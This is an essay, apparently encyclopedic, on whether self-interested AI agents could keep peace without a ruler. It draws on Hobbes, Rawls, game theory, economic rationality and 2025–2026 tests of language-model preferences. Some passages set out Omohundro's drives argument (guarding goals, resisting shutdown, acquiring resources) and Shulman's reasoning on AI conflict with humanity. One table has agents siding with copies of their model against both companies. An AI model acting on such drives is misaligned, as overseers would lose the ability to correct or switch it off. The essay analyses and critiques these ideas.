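# Anarchic societies of self-interested machines and the economic model of the rational selfish agent

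## The idea and the terms it needs

An anarchic society of machines is a group of AI agents that pursue separate goals, want some of the same things, and answer to no common authority. Suppose two companies each run an AI agent, and both agents draw computing time from a pool of processors too small for all their work. Each agent can queue its own jobs and leave the rest of the pool to the other. Each can also flood the queue, cancel the other's jobs, or put time into defences against such attacks. Nobody administers the pool. The companies are in different countries, and no court or regulator can make either agent stop. Could two such agents, or a thousand, still settle into an arrangement that each keeps because keeping it serves its own goals?

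Most of the vocabulary comes from philosophers and economists, who asked this question about people, states and animals long before anyone could ask it about software. The agents in the example are a recent kind. A large language model is a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or perhaps spending money. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so each company in the example is the principal of one agent.

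The word "self-interested" is less clear when an agent acts for a principal, such as a company. The agent might want the processors for its own ends, or it might take them only to serve the company's. Either way, the rival agent in the queue faces the same problem. Each agent has a company above it that can switch it off, but no one is above both agents.

### Anarchy

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), used "anarchy" for any system whose members are free to take resources, and to defend what they hold, "without regulation from above". In everyday speech the word means disorder, but this definition leaves open how much the members fight and whether the result looks orderly. Hirshleifer's 2009 book chapter of the same title opens with five examples: states struggling over the globe's resources, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold-rush miners facing claim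 jumpers, animals with territories, and male elephant seals that fight over harems. Hirshleifer added that tribes and nations have internal law, but their dealings with one another remain mostly anarchic and still show regular patterns.

Anarchy lies between hierarchy and what Hirshleifer called amorphy, a state in which nobody holds on to anything. Fish in the open sea, for example, do not defend territories, because their food moves about too much to be worth guarding. The two agents would be in this state if neither could hold a slot in the queue for longer than an instant. In a hierarchy, some members command and others obey. If one agent gained control of the queue and began allotting time to the other, the anarchy would be over, even if the change was peaceful. Hirshleifer thought anarchy could easily turn into either state, and built a model of the conditions under which it lasts.

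### Modus vivendi

An anarchy can last without being peaceful. Hirshleifer's contestants split their effort between producing and fighting, and they may do so indefinitely. Peace between the two agents is therefore more specific than lasting anarchy, and political philosophers call it a modus vivendi, Latin for "way of living".

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) explained the phrase with the example of a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. He wrote that prudent negotiators look for an "equilibrium point" by drafting the terms so that neither state gains by breaking them and both states know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties, but remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

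Rawls contrasted a modus vivendi with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies all affirm the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One citizen's faith might teach toleration, while another might reach the same principles through Kant or Mill. The test that distinguishes the two kinds of agreement is what a party would do if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to repress heresy, so toleration between them could only have been a modus vivendi, and whichever faith became dominant would have dropped it. Rawls kept the contrast in *Political Liberalism* (1993). *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) explains that the book distinguishes the two by the grounds on which people consent, which are calculations of private advantage in a modus vivendi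 and principles of political justice in an overlapping consensus. Rawls concluded that a peace based on self-interest is inherently unstable, which Basu disputes.

The two agents' logs would look the same under either kind of agreement until one agent lost the ability to retaliate.

The best-known defender of modus vivendi is the British philosopher John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). Gray starts from value pluralism, the view that genuine goods conflict and that no single standard ranks them. If that is right, reasoning will never lead everyone to agree on one best way of life, and politics should look for terms on which different ways of life can coexist. Gray wrote that it is "better to step back from Kant to Hobbes". Bacon (2010) quotes this line in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* and disputes it, objecting that Gray also requires any legitimate settlement to respect a universal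 minimum of morality, which he did not get from Hobbes.

Gray's defence applies only in part to the two agents. It shows why parties might make peace without agreeing about what is good, but not that they can do so without a ruler, because Gray relies on a state to keep the peace. *Modus Vivendi* (Cvijanović, 2006) reports that Gray regards anarchy as a worse threat to human rights today than tyranny. Gray also does not reduce a modus vivendi to private advantage. Its purpose for Gray is "reconciling conflicting goods", as quoted by Rossi in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism*, and even peace is not a supreme good. Rawls's treaty between two states is a closer model, because they have no ruler over them either. Without Gray's additions, a modus vivendi is a peace that each party keeps because doing so serves its own interest at the present balance of power, not because the parties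 share values.

Some parties may not want such peace. *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, Hausheer's review of Gray's book, gives the example of a member of a warrior class who would rather dominate, or go down fighting, than coexist. Likewise, no division of the processors would satisfy an agent that cared more about beating its rival than about getting its jobs done. Hausheer also observed that what one group considers peaceful coexistence can seem like intrusion to another. The agents might both want peace and still disagree about whether, for example, reading each other's job files breaks it.

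### Hobbes's case for a ruler

The classic argument that a peace of this kind cannot hold comes from Thomas Hobbes, who lived through England's collapse into civil war and published *Leviathan* in 1651. He began with the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Because their abilities are roughly equal, they have equal hope of getting what they want. So when two people want a thing they cannot both have, neither sees a reason to give way, and they become enemies.

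Competition then produces distrust, which Hobbes called "diffidence". Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to join forces and take it, and the takers must expect the same from others. Because waiting is dangerous, Hobbes argued, the most reasonable way to be secure is anticipation, which means mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until no one left is powerful enough to be a threat.

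This step holds even if only some people are aggressive. Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but they cannot survive for long against conquerors by defence alone, so they have to expand too. Hobbes also named glory as a cause of quarrel, which leads people to fight over a word or a smile.

The outcome is a war of everyone against everyone. "War" here means a known readiness to fight, whether or not anybody is fighting, just as foul weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Two agents that had never cancelled each other's jobs could still be at war if each kept its defences up and expected the worst. This expectation causes the waste, because nobody works at anything they aren't sure to benefit from.

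Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people to get out of this condition, and they can see by reason that each should give up the right to take everything, provided that the others do the same. Someone who disarms alone is left defenseless against the rest. A promise to disarm is not much help, since nothing is "more easily broken than a man's word", and promises bind because people fear what follows from breaking them. People therefore covenant with one another to obey a sovereign whom they all fear. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, Hobbes wanted that sovereign's power undivided and unlimited. Any limit would invite a dispute about whether the sovereign had overstepped it, and there would be no higher authority to settle the dispute.

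Hobbes allowed one exception, which complicates the argument. Kings have no common ruler, and he compared them to gladiators, with weapons pointed at each other, forts on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Yet he wrote that this does not produce the misery of masterless individuals, because the kings protect their subjects' industry. Some anarchies are therefore bearable by Hobbes's own account, and whether one made up of AI agents would be bearable depends largely on whether the agents would resemble the solitary men or the armed kings.

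Scholars still disagree about what causes the war in Hobbes's state of nature, the condition without government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people there may be short-sighted about their own interests, they may be perfectly rational but in a situation where each one's best choice leaves all of them worse off, or the passions of a few may make things worse for the rest. Commentators used to assume that Hobbes thought everyone was selfish, but most now reject that reading. Rawls thought that Hobbes did not believe in universal selfishness but assumed it because it was accurate enough for politics.

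### Hobbes as a theorist of machines

It is plausible to apply these ideas to software because Hobbes himself described people as mechanisms. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, he asks why automata, engines that move by springs and wheels as a watch does, should not count as having "an artificial life". He describes the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. The state is a larger artificial man, with sovereignty as its soul and reward and punishment as its nerves. He also describes reason as "nothing but reckoning", a kind of adding up. Based on that line, the philosopher John Haugeland called Hobbes an early computationalist, someone who holds that thinking is computation, according to the Mind Hacks blog post *Hobbes the first functionalist* (2006).

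Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, made the comparison in detail. Long drew six propositions from Hobbes: that everything is matter in motion; that causes determine every action; that people may do whatever preserves them; that they rationally follow their own interest; that they are individuals before they are members of any group; and that they are roughly equal. Long argued that these suit reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The propositions about matter and causes fit such programs almost by construction, although Long noted that many of the programs occasionally act at random to explore. Equality is more doubtful, because one agent may have a thousand times the computing power of another. The case for treating them as equals would have to rest on Hobbes's argument that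 the weak can plot and join forces.

Long also ran an experiment in which the agents played a game modelled on the state of nature. Long changed the game so that they could take account of each other's learning and vote by majority to set up a sovereign, which then altered their rewards. With these changes, the agents learned to cooperate. Hobbes's remedy worked in this small artificial world, but that is not evidence that other remedies fail.

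### The prisoner's dilemma

The reading of Hobbes in which rational people are caught in a trap is the easiest to put into numbers. Utility is a number given to each outcome, and it is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. It need not measure pleasure or money, so an agent that cares only about finishing its company's jobs also has a utility for each outcome. When an agent is unsure what will happen, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

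On a single night, each agent chooses either to cooperate (stay within half of the pool) or to defect (flood the queue). The first number in each cell is the first agent's utility, and the second is the second agent's.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the second agent defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the second agent faces the same payoffs. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Taking turns exploiting each other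 would also be worse than mutual cooperation, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Both agents would gain if they switched to cooperation together, but an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Keeping Rawls's treaty is a Nash equilibrium because neither state gains by breaking its terms. Keeping a promise to cooperate in a single round of this game is not, because each agent would gain by defecting.

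Trusting the other agent does not make cooperation the better choice in the dilemma. Suppose the first agent thinks that the second will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected utility of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, so its advantage grows as the first agent becomes more confident that the second will cooperate.

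Long, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, thinks the stag hunt is a better picture of Hobbes's problem. In this game, named after a story of Rousseau's, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a deer, but any of them can run off after a hare and leave the others with nothing. In Long's version, two hunters get 4 each if both stay and 1 each if both desert. If only one deserts, he gets 3 and the one who stays gets 0. The game has two Nash equilibria, both staying and both deserting. The same calculation as before gives an expected payoff of 4*p* for staying and 1 + 2*p* for deserting, where *p* is the probability that the other hunter stays, so staying is better whenever *p* is above one half.

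In a stag hunt, an agent will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will too, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gains by defecting even when it is certain the other will cooperate. Which game the two agents are playing depends on how the processors respond to a flooded queue. If flooding slows the entire pool so much that even the flooder finishes less work than it would by sharing, each agent needs only a reason to expect restraint from the other. If an agent gains by flooding whatever the other does, it needs a reason to give up that gain.

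## The selfish rational agent as a model of machines

The agents that flood the queue in the prisoner's dilemma are rational, in that each has consistent preferences and picks the action with the highest expected utility. They are also selfish, since those preferences concern only the agent's own outcomes. Economists often combine the two properties in one model, the rational selfish agent, or *homo economicus*. But an agent can have either property without the other, and there are better reasons to expect machines to be rational than to be selfish.

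### What rationality requires

The standard theory of rational choice comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added a proof of its utility theorem in 1947. Their agent chooses between lotteries, each a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each outcome. Textbooks now usually give four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.

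Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value it always maximises. To sketch the proof, suppose the best outcome for the first agent is the entire pool of processors and the worst is nothing. By continuity, some chance of getting the entire pool is exactly as good to it as half the pool for certain. If that chance is 80%, half the pool has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where the entire pool has 1 and nothing has 0. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing half the pool with that gamble in any larger lottery. For example, a coin flip between half the pool and nothing is as good as a 40% chance of the entire pool. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

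This agent is cautious enough that it would not risk its half of the pool in a fight for the whole unless its chance of winning was above 80%, even if fighting used up no resources. A rational agent can therefore be quite peaceful without caring about its rival.

### Selfishness as a further assumption

The axioms do not limit what the outcomes can contain, so an agent that wanted its rival's jobs to finish first could satisfy all four. Economists still tended to treat the rational agent as an egoist, and Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) gave two explanations for this.

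One reason economists model agents as selfish is historical. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that, as a first principle of economics, "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". He did not think this was true of people in general, but he thought it was close enough in war and in contract. His successors kept asking whether an economy of egoists could produce good results, and studying that question requires a model with egoists in it.

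The other explanation is a matter of definition. In the theory of revealed preference, choosing *x* over *y* means preferring *x*, so *x* has the higher utility by definition. Someone who gives away his dinner has maximised his own utility because he chose to do it. Sen pointed out that any consistent chooser, egoist or altruist, maximises his own utility "in this enchanted world of definitions". He objected that a choice can be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare is only one. He separated sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you knowingly choose something worse for you than an available alternative. An agent that kept a promise about the queue to the detriment of its own jobs would show commitment. If promise-keeping were written into its utility function, the agent could be called rational, but it would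 no longer be selfish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, rational agents may choose to cooperate if they are not entirely selfish. Suppose the numbers in the earlier table are hours of computing time instead of utilities, and each agent values its own hours plus *w* times the other's. If the rival cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *w* is above two thirds. If the rival defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better when *w* is above one quarter.

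With *w* at zero, both agents defect, as before. With *w* above two thirds, both cooperate without a treaty or a ruler, and they are just as rational. With moderate goodwill, such as *w* at one half, each agent defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector, so the game has two equilibria in which one agent exploits the other.

Unselfishness doesn't guarantee peace either. Suppose one agent's jobs search for malaria drugs and the other's for cancer drugs, and neither agent cares what happens to itself. If each cares only about its own search, the dilemma returns with the same numbers. The economist Philip Wicksteed coined the word "non-tuism" for this attitude, in which someone making a bargain may pursue any goal except the other party's interests. Non-tuism is enough to produce most of the problems of anarchy. This makes the model easier to apply to machines, because we don't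 first have to decide whether a machine has interests of its own.

### From economics to software

Computer scientists who adopted the economists' model had practical reasons. Wellman's *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* gives three premises for the approach, namely that the basic problem is to allocate resources, that it helps to model behaviour as rational, and that one must consider how to decentralise authority. All three apply to a pool of processors that programs from several companies share.

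Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin worked out such a case in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). In one of their examples, two agents, whose designers work for different employers, have letters to deliver around a network of addresses and can exchange letters to shorten both routes. The designers first agree on public rules for the negotiation, and each then builds the agent that does best for their own side under those rules. An agent might gain by hiding one of its letters or inventing one, so Rosenschein and Zlotkin looked for rules under which no designer gains by building an agent that lies. The self-interest in their model belongs to the designers. They also assumed that agents keep their deals, an assumption that may not hold in an anarchy.

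Two decades later, in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described the aim of AI research as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they named *machina economicus*. Real people fit the economists' model badly, and the hope was that software would fit it better. Parkes did not expect a perfect fit. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview by Harvard's engineering school, he gave the example of poker. Researchers had needed decades to essentially solve one variant, with two players and limited bets.

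The obstacle is the amount of computation. An agent that receives one of ten observations and chooses one of ten actions at each of twenty steps needs about 2 × 10⁴¹ operations to find its best plan by brute force. Better algorithms and learned shortcuts greatly reduce the computation, but they produce approximations to the rational agent, and two approximations can behave differently in the same situation.

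Parkes also described an AI car told to reach the city as fast as possible. The car might run red lights after weighing the time saved against the probability of getting caught. In this example, the car has no interests of its own but serves its passenger at everyone else's expense, which is another case of non-tuism.

More recent work has kept the economists' framework. According to *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025), AI agents face trade-offs and respond to incentives just as people do. This is plausible as a claim about rationality, but what counts as an incentive depends on the agent's goals. Money will not sway an agent whose goals it cannot advance. *AI Mediators* (2025) treats designing an agent as a strategic choice, because a design's success depends on what competing designers build. In that case, the rational selfish player may be the company that builds the agent, even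 if the agent fits that description poorly.

### Would machines become rational on their own?

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will come to fit the economic model, even if nobody designs it to. His argument applies to a system that acts to achieve any goal. If its preferences are inconsistent, it will waste resources by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel. A rival can profit by offering the system a series of bets that it accepts willingly but that together are certain to lose it money. Competition, in markets and in natural selection, therefore tends to weed out inconsistency.

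But competition only pushes a system to fix the weaknesses that its competitors are currently exploiting. Omohundro argues that a system able to redesign itself would also look for weaknesses nobody had yet found, and would fix all those worth the effort. In the limit, it would maximise expected utility. It would then guard its utility function against changes, resist being switched off and acquire resources, because nearly every goal is easier to reach that way. Omohundro's example is a chess robot, which would protect itself only because it cannot win games once it is switched off.

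The first half of the argument holds only if a competitor notices the inconsistency, has some way to trade on it, and gains more than it spends on the search. Two agents that share a pool but never trade might stay inconsistent for years. An agent can also protect itself without satisfying all four axioms. For example, an agent that cannot rank its payroll jobs against its backups violates completeness. But if it refuses any trade that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already turned down, no series of trades can drain its resources. Competition therefore supports a weaker conclusion than full expected-utility maximisation. This part of the argument also has no bearing on selfishness, since an agent with circular preferences loses just as much if it works for a charity as if it works for a miser.

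An agent can have reason to improve itself even without rivals, but only if it cares about the future. Suppose rewriting its scheduler would take an agent one hour tonight and save it six minutes on every later night. Let δ be its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to each night's payoff relative to the previous night's. The savings are worth 0.1δ/(1 − δ) hours to the agent today, which exceeds the hour spent only if δ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent that cares only about tonight's batch will leave the scheduler alone. It also has no use for extra processors next week, and no reason to mind if its company switches it off once the batch is done, though it might well resist being switched off before then.

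Competition would not necessarily produce agents with long horizons. A company that wants to clear a backlog over several years could build an agent with a goal that lasts for years, or it could start a fresh short-sighted agent every evening. With the second design, only the company plans ahead. Omohundro's argument is strong for systems that already have lasting goals and can rewrite themselves, but it gives much less reason to think that every useful agent will become such a system.

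Even an agent with all of Omohundro's drives need not start a fight. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that AIs that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, have less motive for conflict than very powerful ones. Such an AI would compare the expected utility of cooperating with that of fighting, as did the agent that needed an 80% chance of victory. Omohundro also credits Shulman with an exception to the rule that systems protect their utility functions. A selfish agent might benefit from giving itself a preference for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and showing its rivals the change so that they would be afraid to attack.

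### Whose self?

It is usually easy to say where a person's self begins and ends, because each person has one body and one set of interests, but software has no such natural unit. Suppose both companies at the pool rent the same large language model from one developer, and each runs fifty copies of its agent. "Selfish" could then mean at least four things.

| If the self is | The agent looks after | At the pool, it |
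|---|---|---|
| the running program | its own process | competes even with copies that work for the same company |
| the company's fifty copies | the team | shares within the team and floods the queue against the rival team |
| the model behind all hundred copies | every program that runs the model | has no quarrel with the rival, and might side with it against both companies |
| the principal | the company's interests | accepts being switched off when the company gains from it |

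Whether copying an agent creates a competitor or an ally depends on how its goal refers to the agent. Copying an agent whose goal is "I finish the most jobs" creates a competitor, because "I" refers to a different agent in each copy, while copying one whose goal is "the payroll runs on time" creates an ally. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme example, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take over. This could be rational, but it isn't selfish in the everyday sense. Only experiments on existing models can settle which row of the table fits them.

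### Altruism in evolved robots

Biologists faced the same difficulty with worker ants, which raise their queen's offspring and have few or none of their own. In 1964 William Hamilton proposed that natural selection favours an altruistic act when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the reproductive success the altruist loses, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule in simulated robots. Eight small wheeled robots and eight food items shared an arena half a metre square, and a robot earned a reward by pushing an item to the white wall. It could keep the reward or give it up so that the other seven robots split a different one. A small neural network controlled both this choice and the wheels, and 33 genes set the strengths of its connections.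 Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations, with a robot's chance of passing on its genes proportional to its score. Waibel and colleagues varied relatedness by mixing clones into the groups, from eight unrelated robots up to eight identical ones. They ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations of five relatedness levels and five cost-to-benefit ratios.

Altruism evolved wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*. Unrelated robots almost stopped sharing, even when the cost was a hundredth of the benefit. Where *r* equalled *c*/*b*, robots shared about half their food at both the start and the end.

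The rule has the same form as the earlier calculation for the two agents. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 hours and gives the other 3, so cooperating is worthwhile when 3*w* is greater than 2. In the rule, relatedness takes the place of *w*, although the robots had no feelings of kinship and could not recognise their clones or remember past encounters. Selection acted on genomes, and a genome could spread by making its carriers help other carriers.

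The rule's success is not very surprising, since Waibel and colleagues set the costs and benefits themselves and made them simply add up. But they could not know in advance whether the rule would still hold when the robots' genetics violated its usual assumptions. In about 59% of the cases they checked, a mutation's effect depended on which variant the robot had at another gene, and many mutations had large effects.

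Developers keep some versions of commercial agents and drop others, although they don't breed them in proportion to the food they collect. If a developer scores each copy on its own output, a copy that helps the others looks worse than one that doesn't. If the developer scores the fleet as a whole, selection can favor helping. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule also means similarity above the population's average, so if nearly every agent in the market ran the same model, two rivals running it would barely count as related. The experiment therefore doesn't show that copies of one model will naturally help each other.

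### What the critics dispute

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, accepted the mathematics of rational choice. In *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*, a panel discussion published by Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues (1998), he called rationality "an empty shell", a method for choosing well given whatever motives the agent has. He complained that economists call this obvious and then assume that agents seek profit and are selfish anyway. Designers who borrow the framework easily import those motives by accident, because the utility functions that are simple enough to compute with usually leave out other agents.

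Castelfranchi thought the framework also distorts how agents pursue goals. An economic agent puts its effort where it would earn the most, and treats goals that pay the same as interchangeable. A goal-directed agent starts with the goals activated by its situation and looks for ways to reach them. At the pool, the economic agent would drop the payroll if something more lucrative came along, while the goal-directed agent would keep trying to run it. Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte pursued the criticism in a paper of the same year, *Limits of Economic and Strategic Rationality for Agents and MA Systems*.

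Castelfranchi said on the panel that there are two ways to make an independent agent take account of the collective interest. One is to reward and punish it from outside, for example with a tax on pollution. The other is to give it motives such as sympathy or loyalty to a group. Parents and teachers have only limited control over such motives, but software designers have somewhat more. Where there is no authority to collect a tax, giving agents these motives may be more useful than rewarding and punishing them.

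The economist Ken Binmore answered on the same panel that a workable society cannot rely on people being saints. He argued that people respond to incentives, so only equilibria last. This doesn't justify selfishness, because whether something is a Nash equilibrium depends on the agents' preferences. If every agent's *w* is above two thirds, universal cooperation is an equilibrium too. Binmore's point is stronger when new agents can enter. Without an authority, nobody can stop a company from adding an agent with *w* at zero, which would collect 5 hours from every cooperator it met. If other companies then copied whichever agent got the most hours, benevolent agents would soon disappear. Benevolence could last if designers kept choosing it even though selfish agents got more hours, or if benevolent agents could tell who they were dealing with.

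In *The Cost of Rational Agency*, Scott Moss attacked the assumption that agents are rational. He examined a simulated market from IBM in which brokers bought news articles and sold them to consumers, and both maximised expected utility. The IBM team had to assume that each article belonged to a single category, that no two articles overlapped and that consumers were alike. Moss blamed these restrictions on the utility functions, which become unmanageable in a more realistic market.

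In his own version, agents had no fixed utility function. They attached labels such as "reliable supply" or "high cost" to their trading partners and revised these labels with experience. With 100 customers, some brokers survived, and the cost of information settled at a little over half its level without them. With 25 customers, there was too little business, and hardly any broker lasted beyond its first round of trading.

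These agents still tried to buy low, sell high and stay in the market. They were self-interested but lacked the stable preferences that the axioms require, which makes them the opposite of Sen's consistent altruist. The simulation shows that a market of self-interested programs can stabilize without utility functions, though one simulation cannot show that utility functions are useless elsewhere.

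### A standard or a worst case

Defenders of the model can accept most of these criticisms if they treat it as a design standard rather than a description. A company has reason to remove circular preferences from its agent, whatever the agent is for, because rivals could exploit them to drain the agent's budget.

They can also treat it as a worst case. David Hume advised those who design a constitution to suppose every man a knave, although he did not believe that all men are. Sen made a related concession that Edgeworth may be right about what egoists would do even if nobody is an egoist. In the same way, one can ask whether selfish machines could live together without a ruler before knowing whether machines will be selfish. If they could, kinder machines would usually manage it more easily. But kindness can make peace harder to keep where it depends on the threat of retaliation, because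 an agent that minds hurting its rival makes a less convincing threat.

Hobbes's glory-seekers are worse than selfish agents, because they would accept a loss to see others lose, which amounts to a negative *w*. In Long's stag hunt, a hunter who deserts a partner loses 1 and makes the partner lose 4, so two selfish hunters can both stay at their posts. If *w* is below minus one quarter, meaning that a hunter would give up one unit to make the other lose just under four, deserting becomes better whatever the other does. The peaceful equilibrium then disappears, even though both hunters are still rational.

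## How far today's AI systems fit the model

Economists check whether people fit the model of the rational selfish agent by offering them choices and looking for a utility function that explains what they pick. Researchers now run the same tests on language models. The models they tested in 2025 and 2026 mostly ranked their options consistently, at least when the options were simple. Some models looked much more selfish than others.

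### Money pumps

An agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it poorer. Suppose an agent at the pool prefers the midnight slot to the 2 a.m. slot, the 2 a.m. slot to the 4 a.m. slot, and the 4 a.m. slot to the midnight slot. It will pay one credit for any swap it likes. It starts with the 4 a.m. slot and 100 credits. A rival trades it the 2 a.m. slot, then the midnight slot, then the 4 a.m. slot again, and collects a credit each time. The agent now has the slot it started with but only 97 credits. After 33 such rounds, it has one credit left.

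According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trader could build money pumps directly from the cycles in language models' rankings. The trader's potential earnings depend on how common such cycles are.

### A forced choice between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) looked for cycles and other inconsistencies in the choices of twelve models. Seven had published weights, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None reasoned at length before answering. Each question offered two investment portfolios, A and B, and gave each one's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary). The model had to reply with a single letter.

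A language model chooses its next piece of text by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. If A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, the model is exp((*a* − *b*)/τ) times as likely to pick A as B, where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At the temperature of 1 that Buchanan and Foster used, a lead of one point makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s, with utilities in place of scores. They have to infer a person's utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly from the seven open models. For the proprietary models, they mostly repeated each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

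They ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | If A and B are the same portfolio, the model is equally likely to pick either | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
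| Transitivity | Its rankings of three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a worse portfolio gradually changes into a better one, the model passes through indifference between it and a third portfolio ranked in the middle | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between A and B unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

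Eleven of the models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. The exception, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857, which means that about one in seven of the chains that could have formed a cycle did.

The models did badly on the two tests that required them to ignore irrelevant details. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means that when the two portfolios were identical, each nearly always picked the same letter. Adding a useless third option also changed the odds between the first two. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest score on this test, 0.122, which means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15.

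Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to the choices. The function gives a portfolio the value μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β is how heavily the agent penalises risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.003 to 0.011, so all were risk-averse. Differences of this size change which portfolio a model should choose. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The safer one is better whenever β is above 0.0056, so GPT-4o (0.007) should take it, while GPT-4o mini (0.004) should take the riskier one.

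### What the portfolio test leaves open

Buchanan and Foster consider the position bias harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the agent gets the same thing either way. But in the seven open models, position alone also determined 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of equal estimated value. It determined none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk.

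A rival that chooses the options and their order could still exploit a model's tendency to favor the option listed first. Suppose a model with a β of 0.005 holds a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, worth 5.0 by the formula. The rival offers a 7% return with a standard deviation of 20%, worth 4.8, and lists this offer first. The values are close enough that the model might accept because of the order. The rival then offers a 10% return with a standard deviation of 31%, worth 4.7. If the model accepts again, it ends up with its original return and more risk, a trade it would have refused if offered directly.

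The high transitivity scores do not rule this out, because Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results before looking for cycles. The averaged preferences almost never cycle, but a rival would face the model's individual choices, which are not averaged. An agent could protect itself by remembering what it has already given up, or by considering every offer in both orders.

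Risk aversion would give an agent more reason to accept half the processors than to fight for all of them, but the models' risk aversion may not persist when the wording changes, and it is even less likely to persist when the choice is about fights rather than portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster set out the same options in a more compact format, the β of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of 60, from 0.009 to 0.00015. When they let four of the smaller models explain their reasoning before choosing, β rose in two and fell in two, while the position bias grew in all four and also changed direction in one.

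The tests also omit von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing two lotteries with a third and differs from independence of irrelevant alternatives despite the similar name. The results are therefore good evidence that these models have a stable ranking of portfolios, but weaker evidence that they maximise expected utility in general.

### Other tests of consistency

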